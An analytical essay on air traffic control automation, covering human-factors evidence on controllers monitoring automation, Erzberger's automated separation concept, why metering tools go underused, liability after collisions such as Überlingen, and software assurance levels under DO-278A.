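When monitoring, controllers took no longer to answer questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a point first. That counts against the argument, since preventing a collision depends mostly on knowing where aircraft are going. The monitoring controllers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, and they might have watched more closely if they had expected to have to intervene. But half an hour is short compared with a working shift, and attention tends to fall during a long watch.

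In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman measured how early controllers notice conflicts. Their simulated sector held an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. Controllers either directed the aircraft and resolved conflicts, or monitored the aircraft and clicked a button when they saw a conflict. According to an unsigned summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, controllers noticed conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when directing and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but caused no such delay in moderate traffic.

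Two minutes is more than the 70 seconds the controller lost by monitoring in the hypothetical table, and it could easily use up the whole margin. But controllers in the experiment also missed 65 per cent of potential conflicts in heavy traffic, compared with 15 per cent in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between directing and monitoring. They weren't used to traffic without fixed routes and might have improved with practice. Still, if controllers who are fully in charge miss most conflicts, keeping them in charge can't be enough to make such traffic safe.

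Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people performed a navigation task after a computer adviser failed. Those who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and the slowdown occurred among people with poorer awareness of the situation. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Although the experiment did not involve air traffic, the National Research Council noted in 1997 that research of this kind relies on the assumption that the same principles apply across many sorts of work. That assumption seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the experiment gives little idea of how many seconds a controller would lose.

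Not all of the evidence agrees. Willems and Truitt cite several studies suggesting that controllers who stop handling paper flight strips think as well or better with less to do, even though they are less involved. Another study, which the National Research Council cites, found that automatic updating of the strips left controllers less aware of the traffic when the radar failed. Automating a clerical task may therefore do little harm until another system fails.

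### Imperfect tools and late interventions

In practice, controllers would have tools to help them monitor traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for detecting conflicts. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was inaccurate, the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. A single conflict is limited evidence, but the result fits the concern that controllers come to rely on a tool and then do worse than they would have alone when it is wrong.

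A controller who does notice a problem must still decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describe this dilemma for a controller who manages only the exceptions. Stepping in early is hard to justify because the aircraft may be about to resolve the problem themselves. Waiting makes the need clearer but leaves less time to act. A computer could help by showing its planned actions, though the controller would still have to judge whether the plan was good.

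Air navigation service providers still worry about moving people into monitoring roles. CANSO's *Monitoring* (2022) observes that changes in air traffic management seem to be pushing people that way, and asks whether it is the right direction.

### Erzberger's alternative

In 2001 Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed the Automated Airspace Concept, a design in which safety would not depend on a controller taking over.

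A ground computer would predict the paths of all suitably equipped aircraft and look for conflicts many minutes ahead. For each one, it would find a change of route, altitude or speed that didn't create another conflict, and send the clearance to the cockpit by data link without needing a controller's approval.

A separate, simpler system would check only the next few minutes. If the main computer missed a conflict or broke down, this system would send the aircraft an urgent manoeuvre. TCAS would remain on board as the last resort. Controllers would look after aircraft without the equipment, deal with emergencies and unusual requests, and manage the overall flow of traffic. AERA, an earlier research programme that the FAA eventually cancelled, had also explored a new role for people in a highly automated system. Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role* describes this role as that of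 a "traffic manager".

Erzberger's design reflects a different conclusion from the same human-factors research. If people who monitor automation are slow to notice trouble and lose their skills, they make a poor backup. That is a reason to build a better backup, but it doesn't show that people should make every decision. Requiring a controller's approval also limits traffic to what one person can follow, however good the computer is.

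Suppose the main computer fails once every 10,000 hours, and the short-range system fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that one in 100 of the main computer's failures has a cause, such as a power cut or bad radar data, that also disables the short-range system. Both then fail about once in 900,000 hours, roughly eleven times as often. The design's reliability therefore depends on how well the two systems are separated. If they share a cable, for example, digging equipment that cuts it can disable both.

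The main computer can also give people more time by solving conflicts early. Suppose that, in the table's double-traffic case, the computer had left the sector free of conflicts for the next eight minutes before it failed. The controller spends 150 seconds noticing the failure and working out where each aircraft is going, then 75 seconds on each conflict. After the eight minutes, a conflict comes due every 60 seconds. The controller loses 15 seconds on each one but can still resolve 18 in time, finishing the last 25 minutes after the failure. That might be long enough to stop new aircraft from entering and let most of the others leave, provided the neighbouring sectors are still working.

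The numbers rest on assumptions that favour Erzberger's case, since pilots may change course to avoid storms and a failure may affect a whole centre. But they show that the time available depends partly on the design, whereas in the panel's curve it shrinks as automation increases.

### Simulations at two and three times normal traffic

Thomas Prevot, Jeffrey Homola and colleagues at NASA Ames tested automated separation with controllers in a series of simulations beginning in the late 2000s. They compared different ways of dividing work between controller and computer, at roughly normal traffic and at two and three times that level. Controllers working by hand could not cope at the higher levels. When the computer resolved routine conflicts and referred the rest to controllers, their workload was manageable, although the automation did not prevent every loss of separation.

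The simulations are good evidence that controllers can work beside a computer that separates most of the aircraft, but weaker evidence about what happens when the computer fails. A system that fails once in 10,000 hours would probably run through weeks of simulation without a fault. Controllers who know that researchers are about to switch something off are also likely to be more alert than those on an ordinary night shift.

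iFly (2011), a European research project, reached a similarly optimistic conclusion about a different design, in which aircraft separate themselves using onboard equipment. It modelled the accident risk and found that the design could safely handle very high demand in cruise airspace. The study tested a computer model rather than real controllers and pilots, so the result depends on whether the model includes the failures that matter.

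The National Research Council was much more cautious about self-separation. It wanted authority to stay on the ground, because spreading it among pilots, dispatchers and controllers could leave people unsure who was in charge. Erzberger's design avoids most of this problem by keeping decisions on the ground, but it conflicts with the panel's advice on data link. The panel wanted data link used mainly for routine messages, with voice radio for urgent or unusual ones. Erzberger's short-range system would send its most urgent instructions by data link, because a computer can do that faster than a controller can speak.

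### Which premises depend on the design

People probably lose awareness and skill under any design that takes decisions away from them. Better displays and regular simulator practice can slow the loss but probably would not prevent it. The increase in traffic, however, is a choice, because a provider could automate separation and keep the number of aircraft the same. It would then give up much of the benefit that airlines would be paying for.

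The premise that a controller must take over holds only for designs that make the controller the backup. The National Research Council assumed that public safety requires controllers to be able to intervene, and even assume manual control, when automation fails. It didn't derive this from the experiments. The assumption was sensible in 1998, because no other backup existed. If somebody built an independent backup and showed that it worked, a controller's slow recovery would matter much less.

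People would still be useful in situations no designer had foreseen, such as a national emergency in which every aircraft has to land. But they could decide which airports to use and which flights to land first while the computer kept the aircraft apart. This would use the ability the panel valued, solving unfamiliar problems, without requiring anyone to take over 24 aircraft in a minute.

The human-factors objection will therefore continue to apply to systems in which a computer decides and a person watches for errors, but it applies to a design like Erzberger's only until the backup is good enough.

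Getting from today's system to Erzberger's is awkward, though, because regulators would want experience with the automation before letting it work unsupervised. The obvious way to get that experience is to have controllers supervise it, which the research warns against. Europe's Master Plan includes this arrangement as level 3 but sets no target date for reaching it. A provider might partly avoid the problem by giving the computer complete charge of some flights and leaving the rest to the controller, who would then stay in practice. Someone would still have to decide which aircraft moves when one of the computer's conflicts with one of the controller's.

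## Why controllers leave good advice unused

Human-factors researchers worry that controllers will rely on automation too much, but controllers can also rely on it too little. Researchers use the term "disuse" for ignoring a tool that works and would help. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) warned in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that disuse could keep air traffic control from gaining the safety and performance benefits of new tools.

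An unused tool isn't always a case of disuse. Controllers who ignore a computer that is often wrong are showing good judgement, and controllers who never learned to use it need training. Disuse is clear only if controllers still ignore the tool once it works reliably and they know how to use it.

### How metering works

The best-documented American case of an underused tool is the FAA's metering system, Time Based Flow Management. It works in four steps:

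1. The computer predicts when each arrival would cross a fixed point on the way to the airport if nobody delayed it.
2. A scheduler puts the arrivals in order and assigns each one a crossing time, allowing for the aircraft's size and the runway's capacity.
3. The controller's display shows how much delay each aircraft still has to absorb.
4. The controller slows the aircraft or turns it off its route until it is on schedule.

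The older method, called miles-in-trail, gives controllers a fixed distance to keep between successive aircraft.

Suppose five airliners are flying toward the same point from different directions at 300 knots, or 5 miles a minute. Landings on the runway must be a minute and a half apart, or two and a half minutes behind aircraft B, a heavy jet. A single spacing that works behind every aircraft must therefore be 12.5 miles, or two and a half minutes of flight. The table gives times in minutes and seconds after noon.

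| Aircraft | Undelayed crossing | Crossing at 12.5 miles | Delay | Crossing with metering | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| B (heavy) | 1:00 | 2:30 | 1:30 | 1:30 | 0:30 |
| C | 2:00 | 5:00 | 3:00 | 4:00 | 2:00 |
| D | 5:00 | 7:30 | 2:30 | 5:30 | 0:30 |
| E | 5:30 | 10:00 | 4:30 | 7:00 | 1:30 |
| **Total** | | | **11:30** | | **4:30** |

Metering saves seven minutes of delay across the five flights. That figure slightly overstates its advantage, because a good controller using the older method would close up the gaps behind the smaller aircraft. But that is much harder when the five aircraft come through several sectors and no single controller handles the whole sequence.

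Aircraft C has to lose two minutes. If it still has 150 miles to fly at 450 knots, slowing to about 410 is enough. With only 60 miles left, it would have to slow to 360, which may not be possible. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explains that aircraft at high altitude have a narrow range of usable speeds. If C cannot slow that much, the controller would have to turn it off its route to add about 15 miles. Metering therefore works best when controllers start early, often while the aircraft is still in a neighbouring centre's airspace.

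### What the auditors found

By 2013 the FAA had installed the system at all 20 of its en route centres. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015) examined seven of those centres and seven approach facilities, and found that use was "fragmented and inconsistent". Most facilities metered only at peak arrival times, and three had a working system but nobody assigned to manage it. In bad weather, staff either turned metering off or ignored its times, although a good schedule is probably most useful when weather has reduced an airport's capacity.

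The delay figure on controllers' displays could be erratic. If a controller slows an aircraft to lose two minutes and the figure then drops to 30 seconds, he has to call the pilot again to undo part of the change. Controllers at six of the seven centres told the auditors that metering increased their workload. Some had to deliver aircraft to one facility at set times and to another at set distances apart. In two safety reports, controllers said that switching to metering during busy periods had made traffic harder to manage, which led to distraction and a loss of separation.

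Controllers had also received little training in metering. In more than 15 years of testing and deploying it, the FAA never ran a national course, and many controllers learned by watching colleagues or taught themselves. In 2015 the agency was introducing a 90-minute online course.

Individual controllers could not fix some of the problems. Centres used different settings, so Oakland could not rely on Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle to start delaying its arrivals. Approach controllers had no metering tool of their own. When aircraft reached them too close together, they had to turn some off their efficient descent routes, which lost part of the fuel saving.

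Controllers leave good advice unused mostly because of justified distrust, poor training or weak management. Some may also have disliked the tool for no good reason, but the audit can't show how many, because the FAA had not yet given them a version that worked reliably.

### What underuse costs

The FAA had spent over $675 million on tools for metering, which means spacing aircraft by time, but it lacked the metrics to measure what they achieved. In Houston, MITRE expected new routes with smoother descents to save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its original range of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. Metering makes these routes easier to fly, but MITRE found that it might also be adding delays, and its estimate left out the cost of those delays.

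Airlines for America (2017), the airlines' trade association, cited an FAA estimate that metering had produced $328 million in benefits between 2010 and 2016, or about $47 million a year, but thought the FAA's estimates were unrealistically large. It also complained that facilities used metering inconsistently, and blamed inadequate staffing and poor integration with traffic managers' systems. If inconsistent use produced benefits, consistent use should produce more, but these figures are too uncertain to show how much more.

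Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the first planned improvement to the system had slipped 15 months, to December 2023. The FAA had also deferred the tool that would extend metering through approach airspace to the runway. It had originally planned to start deploying the tool in 2018 and had set no new date. An undated FAA presentation lists extended metering, which is meant to give controllers more accurate delay figures, as available in at least one location.

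The 2015 audit is still the better account of what controllers do with the system, because GAO's review focused on whether the FAA was meeting its schedule. In 2025 the inspector general reported that the FAA's modernisation programme, which covers far more than metering, had delivered only about 16 per cent of its expected benefits, according to AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds*.

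### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Experiments can isolate cases of controllers leaving good advice unused better than an audit can, because researchers can make sure the advice is sound. Carl Westin, Clark Borst, Brian Hilburn and colleagues studied what they call strategic conformance, which is how closely a computer's way of solving a problem matches that of the person it advises.

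Researchers first recorded how sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, resolved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. About two weeks later, the controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser, but there was no algorithm. Half of the proposals replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the points on the map, and the controllers reported that they hadn't recognised their own work.

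Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of the proposals in their own style and 56.6 per cent of those based on a colleague's, and they responded about a second faster to their own. Style therefore matters, but Westin found it more striking that controllers refused 64 of 256 solutions they had devised themselves. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61.) Even a computer that imitated each controller perfectly would have cut refusals by only about two-fifths, from the 43.4 per cent recorded for colleagues' solutions to 25 per cent.

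Traffic also affected acceptance. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of proposals in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simple traffic. They may have valued help more when they were busy, but Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate the advice.

The researchers also varied what happened if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds. In some runs the proposal expired, and in others it took effect automatically. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, moving from the first arrangement to the second transfers decision authority to the machine, but it made no detectable difference to the results. Controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so they seldom let the time run out. In a longer experiment with more distractions, they might have done so more often, and the arrangement would then have mattered.

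### Why they disagreed with themselves

Controllers may reject good advice because they are prejudiced against computers. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation*, tested this explanation and two others with 14 more controllers. Five experienced controllers received some advice supposedly from a colleague and some supposedly from a computer. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

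Controllers' own inconsistency better explains why they reject good advice. When controllers met the same conflict four times, they usually made the same broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it. They were much less consistent about details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A controller who turned an aircraft left two weeks ago may prefer to turn it right today, and would then reject a safe proposal to turn left.

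The display also seems to affect which solution a controller prefers. Nine trainees used two versions of a display that marks safe and unsafe headings. With the more detailed version, they more often changed an aircraft's speed, either alone or together with its heading. Redesigning a display can therefore make a proposal stop matching a controller's style.

The acceptance rates may not apply to real sectors. The simulations ran at four times normal speed, with no wind or altitude changes. The researchers also told the controllers beforehand that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find their own. These instructions may have made the controllers more likely to refuse the advice. But *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, by Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, describes controllers as very selective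 about automated help, so some reluctance probably exists outside the laboratory too.

Imitating controllers to win their acceptance is also risky. Westin warns that people may trust a system that matches their own style, regardless of how well it performs. Controllers might then approve a bad turn because it is the sort they would have made.

### Building the algorithm around the controller

Computer scientists have proposed many algorithms for resolving conflicts, but controllers use very few of them. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) attributes this to limited acceptance, arguing that many tools are hard to understand, leave out constraints that controllers have to respect, or don't fit the way controllers think.

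Their own algorithm starts from the map of safe and unsafe moves that some experimental displays already show. It treats aircraft already in the sector as moving obstacles and uses their planned routes to work out which points a new arrival can reach without a conflict. It then searches those points for the path with the least delay, avoiding sharp turns and keeping the path as straight as possible. In tests on a Dutch sector, the fastest version found a path in 3.69 milliseconds on average. At that speed, controllers could try alternatives and see the results immediately.

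Zou and colleagues' algorithm follows the general logic that controllers share, so it does not have to learn each person's style. However, a controller who wants to turn an aircraft left will still sometimes get a proposal to turn it right. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers understand or accept the algorithm's proposals.

In 2024 the Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, introduced a simpler tool based on the same idea, a display that helps controllers resolve conflicts. Such displays show which moves are safe and let the controller choose one. Controllers like them, but Zou and colleagues note that they often fail to produce the most efficient solution. If designers win acceptance mainly by leaving the choice to the controller, they will keep building advisory tools.

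### Does disuse keep tools advisory?

Some centres left metering unused at least partly because it was advisory. The FAA installed the first version at all 20 centres but made its use optional from the start. This encouraged patchy use, which made the tool less valuable because metering depends on neighbouring centres taking part. A centre that meters while its neighbours space aircraft by miles gets more work and less benefit, so it has a reason to stop.

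Disuse can also keep a tool advisory by limiting the evidence in its favour. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a computer's proposals are unsafe. It would need to see about 30,000 proposals carried out, none of them unsafe. If the computer makes 100 proposals a day and controllers adopt them all, this takes 300 days. If they adopt a tenth, it takes more than eight years, and the adopted proposals would probably be the easy ones. Westin raises the related concern that controllers biased against a system never give it the chance to perform well, so they may use it even less over time.

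But engineers can avoid much of this problem. They can record every proposal, including those that controllers ignore, and check it against what the surrounding traffic did. This would expose many bad proposals without putting anyone at risk, though it wouldn't show how a pilot would have responded or what other controllers would have done next. Engineers can also ask controllers why they refused. The FAA did little of this with metering. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no clear process for capturing what facilities had learned, and recommended that it create one.

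Even if controllers met every crossing time exactly, they would still choose the turns and speeds and keep the aircraft apart. The computer would have more influence over the order of landings but no authority over separation. Disuse therefore can't be the main reason separation tools remain advisory.

The obstacles to metering seem temporary, since better predictions, training and staffing could remove them, but such obstacles don't go away on their own. Auditors had identified many of the same needs by 2001, and the FAA had still not met them 14 years later.

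The Shannon experiment is also poor evidence that the controller's approval works as a check. All 512 proposals would have resolved the conflict, so none of the 175 refusals was needed to keep the aircraft apart.

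## Legal responsibility for separation

A controller who approves a computer's bad proposal has still given the clearance, so if a collision follows, a court starts with a human decision. If the computer had sent the clearance itself, the court might look instead at the company that wrote the software, the provider that installed it or the regulator that approved it. That possibility would give all three a reason to prefer an advisory tool. The strength of that reason depends on who actually pays after a collision and who risks prison.

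### Where the duty lies

ICAO's Annex 11, the international standard for air traffic services, requires each state to arrange for these services in its airspace. Their first objective is to "prevent collisions between aircraft". A state may delegate the work to a neighbour by agreement, but it keeps sovereignty over the airspace. ICAO's companion procedures, PANS-ATM, set out how control units separate aircraft.

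The American rules are more personal because the FAA addresses its standing order, JO 7110.65, to controllers. In it, the agency states that the system's primary purpose is to "prevent a collision". The FAA would have to rewrite much of the order before a computer could issue clearances, but it can do that without asking Congress, and it revises the order regularly.

Pilots also have a duty. Federal regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. A clearance binds the pilot except in the cases described earlier, but the crew must still look out for other aircraft when the weather allows. A controller and a pilot can therefore both be at fault for the same collision.

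A state that let a computer separate aircraft would still owe the duty under Annex 11, but a court would blame a different party when the state failed to meet that duty.

### Who pays in the United States

The FAA employs most American controllers, so the victims of a controller's mistake sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act makes the government liable for its employees' negligence on roughly the terms that apply to a private person. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. Since 1988, federal law has also barred claimants from suing the employee personally for negligence on the job.

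The act has an exception for "discretionary" functions. Courts apply it when no rule dictated what the employee had to do and the employee's choice was the kind that involves weighing public policy, such as how to spend a limited budget. A controller who forgets about an aircraft isn't weighing policy, and in 1955 the courts let families sue over tower controllers' negligence in a collision at Washington National Airport. But in 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying two aircraft designs, because how closely to check manufacturers' work was a policy choice.

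The 2025 collision at Reagan National, formerly Washington National, led to about two dozen lawsuits. On 17 December 2025, responding to the first of them, the Justice Department admitted that the United States "owed a duty of care to plaintiffs, which it breached", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* (2025). CNN's *US government admits Army and air traffic controller failures* (2025) explains that the filing opened the way for the families to seek damages. AP's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) gives two of the grounds: the controller broke the procedures on when to rely on pilots to keep apart by eye, and the Army crew failed to see and avoid the jet.

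Both are operational mistakes, which the exception doesn't protect. A month later the NTSB also blamed the FAA's failure to monitor and act on safety risks in the surrounding airspace, as Bloomberg Government's *FAA's Failure to Act on Safety Risks Blamed for Midair Collision* (2026) reports. If families had sued over that failure alone, the government would probably have argued that routing helicopters and setting priorities are policy decisions.

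The Federal Tort Claims Act covers negligence by an "employee of the Government", and a computer is not an employee. If a computer issued a fatal clearance, the victims' families would have to show that some employee had been careless in maintaining, testing or supervising it. The decision to let it issue clearances would probably fall under the act's exception for discretionary functions. No court has decided such a case, but the government might well owe less for a computer's mistake than for a controller's, and the families would turn to the manufacturer instead. Most awards also come from a general Treasury fund rather than the FAA's budget. Fear of paying damages therefore gives the FAA little reason to keep controllers in charge.

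### Who pays elsewhere

In Europe the provider or the state usually pays compensation. According to *Liabilities and automation in aviation* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2012), a provider is liable for damage caused by its controllers' negligence and, under some national laws, for damage even when nobody was negligent. In principle a controller may owe compensation too, but many legal systems remove or reduce that obligation for employees unless they were reckless.

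Überlingen produced 13 years of litigation. These were the main civil rulings on who should bear the cost:

| Year | Court | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Konstanz, Germany | Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, against Germany | Germany liable for the Swiss failures |
| 2008 | Konstanz, Germany | The Swiss provider's insurer against the airline, for €2.5 million | Rejected |
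| 2010 | Barcelona | Families of 30 victims against two TCAS makers | $10.5 million |
| 2012 | Barcelona, on appeal | The same | $66.5 million |
| 2015 | Spanish Supreme Court | The same | Makers still liable, but on narrower grounds; one maker's share halved |

The Konstanz court rejected Germany's argument that Switzerland should pay because its controllers were guiding the aircraft. Contissa and colleagues explain that the two countries had arranged the service through letters of agreement that covered only technical matters and that no competent state body had signed. Germany had therefore never validly handed over the task, and it remained liable for what went wrong in its airspace. The court did not set the amount of damages, according to AviationPros' *Germany to pay damages to Russian airline for 2002 collision*. Germany appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court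 could rule.

In the 2008 case, the court called any error by the Russian pilot "completely insignificant" (Expatica, 2008), although the BFU had named the crew's descent as one of the two immediate causes. Because investigators and judges can draw quite different conclusions from the same events, it is hard for anyone to predict their legal liability when a new tool is introduced.

Skyguide, the Swiss provider, set up a compensation fund in 2003 and reached agreements with most of the families. None of the civil rulings in the table made an individual controller pay.

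### What the manufacturer risks

The maker of an advisory tool can argue that the controller should have caught the tool's mistake, but this argument gives it only limited protection. An aeronautical chart has no effect on an aircraft until a pilot uses it, yet American courts have held a chart publisher liable for errors without proof of negligence. According to Marti, Lanzi and colleagues in *Liability and automation*, the judges treated a chart as a product, like a compass, rather than as information, like a book. Courts may treat software the same way, although Marti and colleagues consider the case law uncertain.

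In 2010, a Spanish court ruled against Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of TCAS, over the Überlingen collision because their pilot's guide didn't clearly state that TCAS took priority over a controller's conflicting order. The appeal court also found a design defect because TCAS failed to reverse its advisories. According to *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), the appeal court held the makers exclusively liable for the collision.

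In *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), Spain's Supreme Court cleared the makers over the design, because they could sell only the version that aviation authorities had approved, but kept them liable for the instructions. It also cited numerous and serious failures in Swiss air traffic control. Arizona law, which governed ACSS, lets a court reduce a defendant's share to reflect the fault of others, so ACSS's payments fell by half. New Jersey law, which governed Honeywell, didn't allow a reduction for the fault of parties outside the lawsuit.

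The claim that survived on appeal therefore concerned the failure to say clearly which instruction the pilot should follow. Calling a system advisory doesn't protect its maker from such a claim and may even make one more likely. The families would have had a weaker case if the guide had clearly told pilots to follow TCAS over the controller.

A system that decides for itself leaves its maker more exposed to liability, since no controller is there to catch an error before it affects the aircraft. In *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM* (2013), Contissa, Sartor and colleagues warn that meeting a technical standard doesn't by itself clear a manufacturer. Emanuilov (2017), in *Autonomous Systems in Aviation*, examines two defences under the European Union's product liability directive of 1985. One applies when the defect results from obeying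 a mandatory rule, and the other when nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. He argues that neither suits software that keeps adapting after its sale. A program for separating aircraft could avoid this difficulty by staying exactly as the regulator approved it.

Greater liability for the maker need not prevent a sale. Suppose that collisions cost an average of $50 million a year while controllers decide, and that courts assign 90% of this to the provider and 10% to the maker of its tools. If a computer with authority to decide halves the total to $25 million, but courts then assign 80% to the maker, the maker's bill rises from $5 million to $20 million and the provider's falls from $45 million to $5 million. The provider could promise to cover the maker's extra $15 million and still be $25 million a year better off.

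The bargain works only if the computer is safer and both sides can put a price on the risk. Marti and colleagues note that software risks are very hard to quantify and therefore to insure. A new system has no accident record, and collisions are so rare that it wouldn't acquire a useful one for decades. Both sides would have to estimate the risk from near misses and simulations instead.

### The argument that liability keeps tools advisory

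ALIAS, a European research project that ran in two phases from 2011 to 2016, studied how liability moves when machines take over tasks in air traffic management. Its lawyers and human-factors specialists did not set out to explain why tools have stayed advisory, but their work supplies the materials for an argument with three premises:

1. Liability today rests mainly on the pilots and controllers who make the decisions.
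2. Automation shifts it towards manufacturers, system designers, providers and certifiers.
3. Those who would take on the liability can refuse to build, buy or approve the system.

The second premise is plausible, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II* (2016) treats it as likely. The first is right about who is blamed but misleading about who pays. Marti and colleagues wrote that the allocation of liability focused "almost exclusively" on what pilots and controllers did or failed to do. But the provider or the state normally pays for a controller's mistake already, so the same organisation would often still pay if a computer made the decision.

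The third premise is true only if the new liability is large and hard to pass on. Skyguide's insurer paid €2.5 million to victims' families. The American government can absorb losses that would ruin a company, and it generally doesn't buy insurance. A small software firm is in a weaker position and might reasonably refuse to sell a system that makes decisions unless the provider agreed to cover the firm's liability.

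TCAS is the best counterexample. ICAO gave TCAS advisories priority over the controller's instructions when the Überlingen litigation was only beginning. Engineers continued to develop collision avoidance after the Spanish rulings and produced ACAS X. TCAS differs from a ground system because airlines had already bought it and regulators required them to carry it. That difference suggests a remedy, because a maker has a better defence for building a design when a regulator mandates it, as the Spanish court recognised.

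The ALIAS researchers treated liability as a problem that designers could manage. Their procedure, the Legal Case, has lawyers and engineers review a proposed system before it is deployed. They establish its level of automation, using the grid that Save applied to TCAS, list the ways it could fail, and work out who might be liable for each failure. If someone finds the result unacceptable, the remedies are to change the equipment, reallocate the liability by contract or arrange insurance. Aviation experts who tried the procedure on ACAS X and on remotely piloted aircraft considered its recommendations relevant and useful. The trials did not test whether liability holds automation back, but because the remedies are ordinary ones, human authority kept for legal reasons looks more like a delay in adopting automation.

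### Fear of prosecution

A provider can cover a manufacturer's damages, but no one can serve another person's prison sentence. Prosecutors also look for individuals to charge, whereas organisations usually bear the liability in civil claims. Fear of prosecution might therefore influence people who have no reason to worry about damages.

Controllers in some countries have good reason for that fear. In October 2001 a business jet taxied onto a runway in fog at Milan's Linate Airport and collided with an airliner taking off, killing 118 people. The airport had no working ground radar. The trial court nevertheless sentenced the controller to eight years in prison for failing to establish where the jet was. Officials also received long sentences. An appeal court later cleared two of them, and a pardon law took three years off the remaining terms.

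After the Überlingen collision, Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 the district court at Bülach gave three managers suspended sentences of a year each, blaming them for the night staffing, and acquitted four other defendants. The eighth, a technical project leader, received a suspended financial penalty. He was on leave that night but hadn't told neighbouring centres about the work on the telephone lines.

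Contissa and colleagues welcome this as a case in which judges looked beyond the last person in the chain to the organisation. It is weaker evidence of a change in attitude than they suggest, because a relative of some of the victims had killed the controller in February 2004, so he could not stand trial.

This fear may not by itself keep tools advisory, because advisory tools protect controllers poorly. A controller who follows bad advice may seem to have trusted the computer too much, and one who rejects good advice has to explain why. But supervising an automatic system could be worse. Contissa and colleagues imagine an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link to its pilot and lands by itself. They conclude that a controller who failed to move other traffic out of its way could be charged with negligence, even though he could not control the uncrewed aircraft. Controllers would be sensible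 to refuse such responsibility under supervised automation, which is Europe's level 3. Their objection would largely disappear if the law also relieved them of responsibility for aircraft that the computer separates. The TCAS rules already do this for the length of a manoeuvre.

A manager or regulator who approves an automatic system signs a document that a prosecutor can later use as evidence, whereas one who keeps the existing arrangement seems to have done nothing. But the Bülach court convicted managers largely for failing to correct a known weakness, which makes inaction look legally riskier. If an automatic system had a proven record of preventing collisions, a manager who declined to install it might have to explain that decision in court.

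A comparison between countries also counts against the threat of prosecution as the main explanation. American prosecutors rarely charge controllers over honest mistakes, yet computers have no more authority over separation in the United States than in Italy or Switzerland. The comparison is rough, because the countries differ in many other ways and follow the same international standards.

Some people would want a person to answer for a collision even if computers caused fewer of them. That demand could keep limiting automation however much the technology improves, but it doesn't require a controller to approve each clearance. The court at Bülach, for example, convicted four people who had not spoken to either crew.

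## Software assurance and certification

Before a provider puts new software into service, someone has to be satisfied that it is safe enough. The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence they need. A failure usually does less harm if a controller sees the output first, so an advisory tool generally needs less evidence than one that instructs aircraft itself. Developers can therefore have a financial reason to keep a human in charge, whatever they think of controllers' judgement.

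### From hazard to assurance level

Engineers first identify a hazard, such as a computer choosing a turn that puts two aircraft on a collision course. They then grade the worst result they can realistically expect, from no effect to catastrophic. The grade determines how often they can tolerate the hazard. A few minutes' delay might be acceptable every week, but a collision perhaps only once in a billion hours.

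Engineers can estimate how often a power supply will fail by testing a thousand copies and counting how many burn out. Software doesn't wear out, but a bug gives the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs occur, and it can go unnoticed for years until they do. Engineers can't reliably measure software's failure rate in advance, so the standards regulate how it is developed. The more harm a program could cause, the more carefully developers must specify, check and test it. The required degree of rigour is called the assurance level.

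The main standard for software in ground systems is DO-278A. Europe publishes the same document as ED-109A, according to *DO-278A & ED-109A*, a page by LDRA, which sells software testing tools. Rapita Systems, another tool maker, describes DO-278A as the primary document that authorities such as the FAA and EASA use to approve this software. The standard has six levels, which LDRA matches to those of DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft. The last column below gives a rough idea of the work involved.

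| Worst effect of a failure | DO-278A | DO-178C | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | AL1 | A | All of AL2, plus tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome |
| Hazardous | AL2 | B | All of AL3, plus tests of both outcomes of every decision and more independent checks |
| Major | AL3 | C | Trace detailed requirements to the code, and run every statement in tests |
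| None assigned | AL4 | None | Something between AL3 and AL5 |
| Minor | AL5 | D | Test the software against its overall requirements |
| No effect | AL6 | E | Nothing further |

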